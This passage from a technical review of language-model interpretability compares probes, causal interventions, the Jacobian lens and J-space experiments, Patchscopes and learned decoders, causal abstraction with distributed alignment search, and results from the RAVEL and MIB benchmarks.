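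Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. With a sparse autoencoder, they rewrote the state at layer 20 as a sum of features, each a direction d_i with a strength f_i. The probe's score is then approximately a sum too:

w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

To find the features behind the probe, the researchers ranked features by the size of w·d_i, which measures each feature's alignment with the probe. They also ranked features by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then instructed the model to answer falsely, removed 16 features at a time, and counted how often its answer flipped.

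| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and strength | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score over three times as much as those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Ranking by alignment alone ignores f_i, so a well-aligned feature can rank high even if it is seldom active. The best set came from a method that uses both alignment and f_i.

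The most aligned features still flipped several times as many answers as random ones, and removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%. The model therefore uses the direction that this probe reads, but a feature's alignment with that direction doesn't establish how much it influences the answer. The preprint tests this on one model and mainly at one layer.

In the preprint *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) investigated when in training a readable direction can be used to change a model's answer. Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint, Xun trained a probe to read the variable needed for a simple task, added the probe's direction to the hidden state, and compared the effect on the answer with that of adding random directions of the same length.

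The probes had an AUC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards in every model. Pushing along their directions had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the answer the wrong way. It clearly moved the answer the right way only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000. At Xun's threshold of two standard deviations, chance alone would produce about two clear effects in 48 tests.

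Xun's title suggests that a causal effect appears some time after the information becomes readable, but the experiment doesn't show how long this takes. The information was readable at the first checkpoint, and no lasting causal effect had appeared by the end of training, 142,000 steps later. The planned tests of when the effect begins were inconclusive, and Xun rates a repetition on two OLMo-2 models as weak support.

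The models did learn to use some information about the answer. In the largest one, the AUC for separating right from wrong answers using the output rose from 0.524, close to chance, to 0.909. The information plausibly reached the output along directions other than the probe's. Xun accepts that the result shows only that a direction that is good for reading information may be bad for writing it, not that steering is impossible.

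### Used or unused, readable or unreadable

Every combination of the two properties has a documented case.

| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Coarse part of speech in BERT: a probe is 92.3% accurate, and removal lowers word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9% | The last subject token in GPT-2 XL: restoring the layer 15 state adds 8.7 points to the answer's probability, but the logit lens gives the answer an average rank of 999.5 |
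| Unused | The quotient at the token for D: a probe has an R² of 0.96, but the output is the same when another quotient replaces it | Sixteen random features in Gemma-2-9B: removing them changes the truth probe's score by 0.2% and flips 0.8% of answers |

The GPT-2 XL case combines causal tracing by Meng and colleagues with readings by Geva and colleagues, who didn't restrict their readings to layer 15. In this case, "unreadable" means only that the lens doesn't pick out the answer.

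Neuropsychologists call this kind of pattern a double dissociation. If one patient can speak but not understand, and another can understand but not speak, a clinician can't infer either ability from the other. Likewise, researchers still need an intervention after finding a high probe score, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. A large causal effect doesn't identify the content of a state, so they need a readout for that. The two measures also can't both be rough estimates of a single quantity, such as how much a state matters.

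If replacing a state changes the answer, the later layers must be extracting something from it, so the state can be unreadable only to a particular readout. But a readable state can be entirely unused, like the last-layer state at "Needle" when the model predicts "Seattle".

### What a failed removal leaves open

Outside such cases, researchers infer that a property is "unused" because removing it had no effect, but a removal can have no effect for other reasons. The state may contain a second copy of the property. Suppose the state is (z, z), with z = +1 for Seattle and −1 for Paris, and later layers choose the city by the sign of the sum. A probe can read the city from the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, z), whose sum has the same sign, so the answer doesn't change even though the model uses the city. Other positions may also hold copies, and later components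 may compensate for the removal, which is called self-repair.

Amnesic probing partly addresses this by repeating the removal until no linear classifier succeeds, which would also remove the second coordinate. Elazar and colleagues assume that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't use the information either, but this assumption doesn't hold for non-linear codes.

This is a serious objection to the bracket study, where the same directions mattered once the researchers removed them from the queries and keys, and to Xun's, where each test pushed along a single direction. It is a weaker objection to the arithmetic study. Darade and Thorat replaced everything that the output positions read directly from the token for D, at all ten layers, so a second copy of the quotient in that state couldn't have preserved the answer. A copy at another token could have, but when they searched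 for the attention links the models need, they found mostly separate routes for N, B and D. Keeping only about a fifth of the links preserved 93.4% accuracy.

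## Can a readout be derived from causal effects?

A probe learns from labels, so it can score well on information that the model never uses. Researchers can instead build a readout from the model's responses to intervention. They slightly change a hidden state, record which words become more likely, and use the results to translate other states into words.

The results form a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. If a hidden state and the model's final state each have 1,600 numbers, the table has 1,600 × 1,600 entries. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final state changes when one number in the hidden state changes very slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to calculate derivatives during training, can compute these entries without testing each small change separately.

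### A linear map for each relation

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) derived a separate map for each relation. Let s be the state at the last subject token, and F(s) the final state from which the model predicts the object. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they used the approximation

F(s) ≈ W · s + b

W is the average Jacobian of F over a few example subjects, and b is the average remainder. To read a new subject, the researcher computes W · s + b and applies the unembedding. For Miles Davis, the instrument map gives "trumpet". The invented map M_city, which copied one pair of coordinates from a six-number state, is a simple map of this kind.

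"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations. For 48% of them, a linear map applied to the subject state reproduced the model's answers for most subjects, which suggests that the subject states contain those attributes in a consistent form. In many other cases, the model could name the object but no linear map recovered it from the subject state. The model may look up those objects using weights in later layers, or use information from other positions.

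The method only works if the researcher already knows which relation to ask about. The instrument map would probably return an instrument even if given the state at "Needle".

Li and Janson built a readout without this restriction, using optimal ablation. To read the last token's state after some layer, they replace the output of every later attention layer with its optimal constant and let the later MLPs run normally. This readout gives the model's prediction if no more information arrives from other positions. They report that it comes closer to the model's final prediction than the tuned lens does. But if the readout returns "Seattle", the state may already have contained the city, or the later MLPs may have retrieved it.

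### The averaged Jacobian

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It uses one matrix per layer for all relations and all text:

J_l = E[∂h_j(L) / ∂h_i(l)]

The average runs over every position i, every position j that is the same as i or later, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text with 128 tokens each. The readout of a state h at layer l is then

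J-lens: p = softmax(W_U · LN(J_l · h))

Setting J_l to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. If the later layers rotate every state the same way, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, J_l is that rotation and the J-lens reads the state correctly.

Including later positions matters for the last subject token. At "Needle", the other two lenses predict the next word, while the J-lens returns words that the state makes more likely at that position or any later one, which could include "Seattle". In his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. He attributes most of the full J-lens's improvement over the logit lens to the later positions.

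Averaging the derivatives over many passages separates what a state generally makes the model likely to say from how one prompt uses it. It also limits how much of the later layers' computation the lens can reproduce. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(is_Space + is_Needle − 1) and writes "Seattle". In a sentence about the Space Needle, its input is 1, and a small increase in is_Needle raises its output by the same amount. In a passage with neither word, its input is −1, and a small increase has no effect. If one passage in a thousand mentions the tower, the average derivative is about 0.001. The J-lens would therefore show "Seattle" only after the neuron had written it. The tuned lens instead learns any correlation between a state and the final prediction, so it can show an answer before the model has computed it.

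Gurnee and colleagues saw this difference in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They number layers from 0 to 100 by relative depth. On a prompt that requires identifying Mars before answering "red", the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens returned meaningless fragments below layer 58, and the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards.

They then compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where the unspoken step was known. In all six, the J-lens ranked that step higher on average than the other lenses did, though only modestly higher than the logit lens in two. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the next word. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for the unspoken word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction for it.

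### The J-space

The matrix W_U · J_l has one row, v_w, for each word w in the vocabulary, and each row is a direction in the residual stream. Apart from the normalisation, the score of w is the dot product of v_w with the hidden state. The vocabulary has more words than the stream has dimensions, so almost any state is a combination of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that are a weighted sum of at most k of these directions, with no negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less.

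The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows why the limit matters. Every point in the plane is a sum of the three with non-negative weights. If only one direction can be used at a time, the space consists of three rays, and most points lie outside it. The J-space part of a state is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the state minus that point.

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the hidden states beyond what random directions explained. It may still matter, because in the middle layers the next MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens direction as to a random one. This measurement fed each direction to the MLP alone, so it only approximates a normal run.

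To test a direction's effect, the researchers swap two words. They read how strongly the state points along v_s and v_t, exchange the two values, and leave everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged:

h → h + V(σ(c) − c), where V = [v_s v_t] and c = V⁺h

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, extracts the two coordinates even if the directions aren't perpendicular, and σ swaps them. If c is (3, 0.5) for "spider" and "ant", σ changes it to (0.5, 3).

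### Swapping unspoken steps

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model named rugby. They then made a fuller vector for each concept by taking the model's state after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average state for 100 other concepts. Only 6% to 7% of this vector's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part put the target among the model's top five words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

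Some of this contrast follows from the definition, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on words. The researchers also scaled every change to the same length, although the J-space part is normally only about a quarter as long as the rest. The figures therefore compare the effects of equally large changes and don't measure the share that each part contributes in a normal run.

Questions with an unspoken step are a stricter test because the swapped word is not the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider first. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". On 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

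The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly at different depths. Swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests the model uses the step before it has computed the answer. Nanda raises a related possibility, that a general direction for "Frenchness" contributes to both "France" and "Paris". He thinks the timing makes this unlikely, although in some prompts he tried on another model, swapping the step and swapping the answer worked about equally well.

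Gurnee and colleagues next built a probe for each unspoken step without using the J-lens. They averaged the states from several prompts that implied the same step, then subtracted the average over all steps. About 10% to 15% of the probe's variance lay in the J-space. They swapped the part inside the J-space and the part outside it separately on 90 prompts. In a further run, they swapped the part outside while holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values in every layer.

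| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target in the top five | Two-step question: intended answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Single J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept or probe | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

They conclude that the rest works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place, where it still supports the original answer. The drop from 28% to 6% shows that the rest can seldom override the J-space, but the rest might still have an effect if the J-space held nothing about either concept.

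An arithmetic example tests the timing of the readout. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths in Opus 4.5. The researchers then changed each value without using the lens, by adding a difference between average states. Changing 21 redirected the answer around layer 71, changing 42 around layer 79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the J-lens directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect. The first addition therefore seems to happen outside the J-space, which receives only its result.

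### One-step factual recall

Completing a prompt such as "The capital of France is" requires no unspoken intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues list this kind of one-step factual recall among the tasks that are largely independent of the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, likewise says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space.

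The main evidence comes from ablation. At every token, the researchers removed the hidden state's components along the ten most active J-lens directions. They did not remove directions for words already among the model's ten most likely outputs. The light, medium and heavy ablations differed in how many layers they covered.

| Result of heavy ablation in Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near normal performance | MMLU multiple choice, finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), odd one out, sentiment, judging whether sentences are acceptable |
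| Well below an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia questions (TriviaQA), analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, decoding a Caesar cipher |

The ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. It had much less effect on most next-word predictions in ordinary documents. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the internal ones.

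These results only partly support the claim about factual recall. MMLU lists the answer among its options and SQuAD includes it in the passage, so neither requires the model to produce a fact from memory. TriviaQA does, and performance on it fell sharply. But many trivia questions describe their subject indirectly, so the ablation may have removed an unstated intermediate step rather than the ability to recall. None of the tasks isolates prompts like "The Space Needle is in the city of". At the end of that prompt, the procedure would also leave "Seattle" unablated, since it is among the likely outputs.

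Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" at every token across the middle layers, in prompts about the capital, the main language and the continent. The same swap changed "Paris" to "Beijing", "French" to "Chinese" and "Europe" to "Asia". Anthropic points out that one swap would not have changed all three answers if the model used a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. The full test covered four kinds of subject, with four relations each, and the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words, with months and animals in between.

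Ablation and swapping can both be right, because a part of the state may be sufficient to redirect an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose the J-space part of the state at "France" adds 3 to the score of "Paris", and the rest adds 2 (invented numbers):

| | Score of "Paris" | Score of "Beijing" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 5 | 0 | Paris |
| J-space part removed | 2 | 0 | Paris |
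| J-space part swapped for China | 2 | 3 | Beijing |

Removing the J-space part leaves enough evidence for the right answer, but swapping it also adds evidence for a wrong one. If the J-space part contributed only 1.5, an ordinary swap would leave "Paris" ahead by 2 to 1.5. A double-strength swap would subtract 3 from "Paris" and add 3 to "Beijing", so "Beijing" would win by 3 to 0.5. This could explain the 25 additional successes at double strength, and it fits the finding that swaps worked best when the original state pointed strongly along the J-lens direction for the subject.

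The swap also replaced the subject, a word in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a subject state contains an attribute that the model later reads. Testing that would require a causally specific swap, replacing "Seattle" with "Paris" in the state at "Needle".

Another experiment found that the importance of a J-lens direction depends on its depth and on the task. The model read about a trip with "croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower", then had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the early part of the middle layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Removing the direction in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either case. Across 63 such items, the earlier J-space content was necessary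 for avoiding the implied concept but not for naming it.

### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

The J-lens is derived from causal effects averaged over many texts. A direction that usually influences the output may have no influence in a particular task, so the J-lens may produce words that the model does not use in that task.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a switch to another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed its choice of author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted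 into it. In those two tasks, the language was readable in the J-space, but the model didn't use that representation.

Whether a line's length was readable in the J-lens depended on what the model had to do with it. When the model had to continue text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping the directions for the forties with those for the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, the J-lens showed numbers at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65".

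### Early layers and names of several tokens

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the average Jacobian fails so far from the output. This seriously limits the J-lens for studying factual recall, because most of the lookup was over within the first quarter of the layers in the smaller models studied by Nanda's and Hochman's groups. If the same proportion holds in Claude, most of the lookup happens before the J-lens becomes readable.

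A test that doesn't use the lens suggests something changes at that depth. The researchers replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, (1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A, and varied α from 0 to 1. In early layers, the state moved gradually from one country to the other as α increased. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This makes it less likely that the boundary is purely an artefact of the lens, but facts could still be readable below the boundary.

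Like the logit lens, the J-lens can return only single tokens. When the unspoken step was photosynthesis, the best it could return was "phot". Even when every concept has its own token, the J-lens returns a list that doesn't show how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without any indication that the spider has eight legs. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

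To represent longer words, they built a variant called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally complete, and averaged the model's states at the end of those passages:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for the word w, μ is the average for all words, Σ describes how the coordinates vary together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If hidden states followed a normal distribution and the probability of w depended only on the state, this formula would approximate the average derivative of that probability, much like the J-lens.

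The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. Replacing the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". However, in early layers the template lens sometimes returned the final answer instead of the unspoken step, a fault it shares with the tuned lens. Real hidden states don't satisfy the assumptions behind the formula, so the templates also pick up correlations.

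### Replications and outside views

Nanda reports that he reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He finds the evidence for some shared store of intermediate results compelling, and the J-lens a useful but imperfect way to read it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and return false ones. He thinks errors in a direction matter more when a researcher uses it to intervene, because the intervention also adds the error to the state. He also suggests that storing information in the shared format has little benefit if only one later circuit ever uses it.

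*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* applied the method to a Gemma 4 model. Three independently fitted Jacobian lenses gave matching concept ranks on 50 descriptions of materials. This is evidence that the lens is stable in a second open model, but it doesn't test whether the lens can read out facts about named subjects.

The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a version of that theory, see close parallels in the results. The other commentators in Dehaene and colleagues' collection either find the case inconclusive or decline to judge it. The measurements of what can be read with the lens don't depend on the comparison with the theory.

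### Letting a model describe the state

Other readouts use a language model to translate hidden states and can return whole phrases. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) insert a hidden state from one prompt into a second prompt designed to make the model describe that state. The second prompt might give short descriptions of Syria and Samsung and end with a placeholder. If they replace the placeholder's state with the one from "Needle", the model may continue with "observation tower in Seattle". The method needs no training, and the model's own later layers do the translation.

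Those layers can also look up facts. If a state contains only the identity of the Space Needle, the model could still produce "observation tower in Seattle" by recalling the city after the insertion. The description would then be true of the tower but include information that wasn't in the state. The J-lens is less prone to this problem, since a fixed matrix can't perform a lookup that depends on a combination of inputs.

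Trained decoders have the same difficulty. One kind takes a hidden state and a question as input and is trained on examples to produce the answer. Another kind, the natural-language autoencoder, pairs a model that describes the state with a second model that reconstructs the state from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. But if the second model already encodes the Space Needle's location, "the Space Needle" and "the Space Needle in Seattle" may produce equally good reconstructions, so we can't tell from the reward whether the state contained the city. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods require more resources than the J-lens and can produce claims with no basis in the state.

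Comparing decoders can't show which one is right unless the researcher knows what the state contains. Gurnee's group gave an automated investigator readouts from Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to judge 18 claims about the model's internal states in six transcripts. With the J-lens, the investigator did about as well as with a natural-language autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on two. In one of those two, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night, and the model replied in Russian. One claim was that the model already represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those positions. But the accepted answers came from earlier work with the autoencoder, so the lens may have missed information in the state, or the autoencoder may have introduced it.

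For factual recall, a more direct control is to give the decoder the words "Space Needle" without any hidden state. If it outputs "Seattle" just as reliably, the same output from the state is no evidence that the state contains the city. A stronger test is to edit the model under study so that it places the tower in Paris, and leave the decoder unedited. The decoder should then output "Paris" if it reads the city from the state, and "Seattle" if it retrieves the city from its own weights. If the edit acts only in layers above the one being read, the decoder can't pass this test, because the state hasn't changed. With Patchscopes, the researcher can also freeze the later MLPs at the inserted position and check whether the city disappears from the description.

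Gurnee and colleagues tried to limit invented content with an "oracle lens". One model generates ten short phrases for a state, and a second model, kept fixed while the first trains, converts each phrase into a direction. The reconstruction of the state must be a weighted sum of these directions, so a phrase helps only if the state has a component along its direction. For an email in a test scenario about blackmail, where the J-lens could return only "black", the oracle lens returned "expose his affair and". On average, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's states, after rescaling to give all directions equal weight.

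## Can the causal effect be traced to a named variable or feature?

The J-lens and the trained decoders turn a hidden state into words, and the researcher then has to work out what part those words play in the computation. In causal abstraction, the researcher starts instead with a simple algorithm that has named variables, such as the country and continent of a city. They then propose which part of a hidden state carries each variable, and test the proposal by swapping that part between two inputs. The name "continent" fits only if the swap changes the model's answers in the same way that changing the continent would change the algorithm's output.

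### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory. An interchange intervention patches activations from a run on one ordinary input, the source, into a run on another, the base. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree.

One example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "True" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results.

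| | Left pair | Right pair | Left matches | Right matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | yes | no | False |
| Source | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | no | yes | False |
| Base, with "right matches" from the source | | | yes | yes | True |

Neither input gives "True" by itself. If moving the activations of a few neurons from the source to the base produces "True", that is good evidence that those neurons carry the result for the right pair. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for which every prediction of this kind holds. In trained networks the agreement is usually partial, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

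accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm agree / all swaps tested

Ablation fits the same framework, but with a much cruder algorithm. Besides the input and output, the algorithm has only one variable, which records whether the experimenter removed the component. As Geiger and colleagues point out, it has no variable for the values of the concept under study. An ablation can therefore test whether a model uses a concept, but not how the model uses it.

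### Changing a city's continent but not its country

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies interchange interventions to facts. For example, the base prompt might be "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city". If a researcher has found the part of the hidden state that carries the continent, moving that part from the Tokyo prompt to the Paris prompt should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap in a prompt about Paris's country should leave the answer as "France". Swapping the whole state would fail this test because it would move everything about Tokyo into the prompt, including its country. The J-space swap of France for China didn't test this, since it aimed to replace one subject with another.

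The predictions depend on which algorithm the model uses. It might look up the country and the continent separately, or look up the country and derive the continent from it.

| Part moved from Tokyo to Paris | Separate lookups | Continent derived from country |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | France, Asia | France, Asia |
| Country | Japan, Europe | Japan, Asia |

Only the country swap distinguishes these algorithms. If it also changes the continent, the researcher may have picked the wrong part of the state, or may have picked the right part in a model that derives the continent from the country.

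Finding the right part is difficult because it need not line up with individual coordinates. Suppose a state has two coordinates, and the model reads the country along u = (0.6, 0.8) and the continent along v = (0.8, −0.6). A positive value means France or Europe, and a negative value means Japan or Asia. If both values are 1 for Paris and −1 for Tokyo, the states are

Paris = u + v = (1.4, 0.2)

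Tokyo = −u − v = (−1.4, −0.2)

| Swap | New state | Country value | Continent value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1.4, 0.2) | −0.68 | −1.24 | Japan, Asia |
| Second coordinate | (1.4, −0.2) | 0.68 | 1.24 | France, Europe |
| Direction v | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | −1 | France, Asia |

Swapping one coordinate changes both attributes, and swapping the other changes neither. A researcher who tested only single coordinates would conclude that the state doesn't separate the country from the continent, although it separates them perfectly along the directions u and v.

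### Learning the subspace to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger's group introduced in 2023, finds such directions by training. If the columns of Q are k perpendicular unit vectors, the swap is

h_new = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The network's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only Q, to minimise

loss = −log p(answer predicted by the algorithm | h_new)

For the continent variable, each training example is a pair of cities, and the predicted answer is the source city's continent. The algorithm was not visible in the weights of a network trained on the shapes task, but Geiger's group found a rotation of the hidden vector that revealed it.

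A subspace trained only to change the continent may change other attributes too. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training objective, which rewards keeping the model's original answers to questions about the other attributes. They call this version multi-task DAS.

### RAVEL

RAVEL is both the paper's title and the name of its dataset, which covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The 3,552 cities have six attributes each: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. For each attribute, three scores describe a swap:

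- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to the source's value.
- Iso is the share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same.
- Disentangle is the average of the two.

This directly measures causal specificity. The researchers tested Llama-2 7B at the last token of each name and reported the result from the best of its 32 layers. They held out either a quarter of the entities or a quarter of the prompt templates for the final test.

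They also tested sparse autoencoders, which need no labels during training. A sparse autoencoder converts a state h into a longer list of features f and back again:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec f + b

Training brings ĥ close to h while a penalty on f keeps most features at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the state. The autoencoder here had 16,384 features for a state of 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier selected the features that best predicted each attribute.

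| What the researchers swapped | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Selected principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace found by a probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Subspace learned by DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Subspace learned by multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

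"Neurons" here means single coordinates of the hidden state. The learned subspaces did best, but changing nothing would already give a Disentangle score of about 50%, with an Iso of nearly 100% and a Cause near zero. Swapping sparse autoencoder features scored slightly below that baseline, and multi-task DAS scored only about 10 to 16 points above it.

Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. Multi-task DAS did well with about 4% of the state's dimensions, or roughly 160 of 4,096. For the country of a city, Cause was already fairly high at layer 8, but Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. After the country is available, the middle layers apparently make the attributes easier to change separately.

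Huang and colleagues could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that used labels did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the problem comes from the model's states or the data rather than from one training procedure. The attributes are therefore less neatly separated than in the earlier six-coordinate example, where each attribute of the Space Needle had its own pair of numbers.

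### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RAVEL's comparison put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage because the classifier chose features that predicted an attribute rather than ones that changed it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) removed this disadvantage by training a mask for each of neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder features to select the units that made the swaps work best. DAS was the only method that could also learn new directions from the swaps.

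The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes RAVEL's questions about a city's continent, country and language. Half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one, so leaving the model's hidden states unchanged would score about 50%, or more where the two cities share the swapped attribute. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy at the best layer.

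| What the researchers swapped | Gemma-2 2B: continent, country, language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent, country, language |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 85%, 67%, 70% | 83%, 64%, 70% |
| Selected neurons | 71%, 65%, 58% | 80%, 59%, 64% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 72%, 56%, 59% | 72%, 57%, 57% |
| Selected principal components | 70%, 53%, 56% | 74%, 54%, 57% |
| Whole state | 62%, 57%, 56% | 62%, 53%, 57% |

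These results confirm RAVEL's ranking in two newer models. Sparse autoencoder features beat neurons by a point in two of the six comparisons and lost by 2 to 9 points in the other four, even though the selection now used causal effects. Training a dictionary to reconstruct states evidently doesn't guarantee that its features match the variables a researcher has in mind. DAS's advantage is less surprising, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, because only DAS builds its features to fit the proposed algorithm.

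In the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, a test pair can separate the position of the correct option from its label only if the two prompts use different labels. For example, the base might have options labelled A to D with the fourth correct, and the source might have options labelled P to S with the second correct. The model should then answer "B", the second label in the base, if the swapped part carries the position, and "Q" if it carries the label. In Llama-3.1 8B, swapping the whole state at the best layer gave the predicted answer every time for the label, but only 68% of the time for the position. DAS reached 91% for the position.

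The clearest failure was in arithmetic. People who add 17 and 25 carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does the same, replacing its "carry" variable with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change its answer from 42 to 32. No method found such a variable in Gemma-2 2B, where the results were at chance, and the best result in Llama-3.1 8B was 65%. According to Mueller and colleagues, the models may add numbers in some other way, or they may represent the carry non-linearly, in which case swapping along straight directions would miss it.

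### The subspace illusion

A learned swap can change the output as the algorithm predicts even if the model doesn't use the swapped direction to carry the variable, because gradient descent may have found a direction that activates a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that Makelov's group defines an illusion too broadly, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. It also attributes the illusions that the group found in practice to how the group trained and evaluated its directions.

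The dispute is partly about the word "illusion", but the dormant pathway remains a real possibility whatever it is called. Swapping the whole state is a useful check. If a layer passes on the variable, the swap should transfer it, along with much else. The directions that Makelov's group found in GPT-2 XL failed this check, but the labels in the multiple-choice task passed it.

Where the swap is made also matters. Makelov's examples depend on dimensions that an MLP's output matrix discards. RAVEL and most of the new benchmark's tasks make their swaps in the residual stream, where no single matrix discards dimensions for all later layers. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

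### What an unrestricted map can do

DAS rotates the state, swaps some coordinates, and rotates it back. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. More generally, a researcher can use any invertible map φ:

1. Convert the base and source states to φ(h_base) and φ(h_source).
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the first with those of the second.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ and let the network continue.

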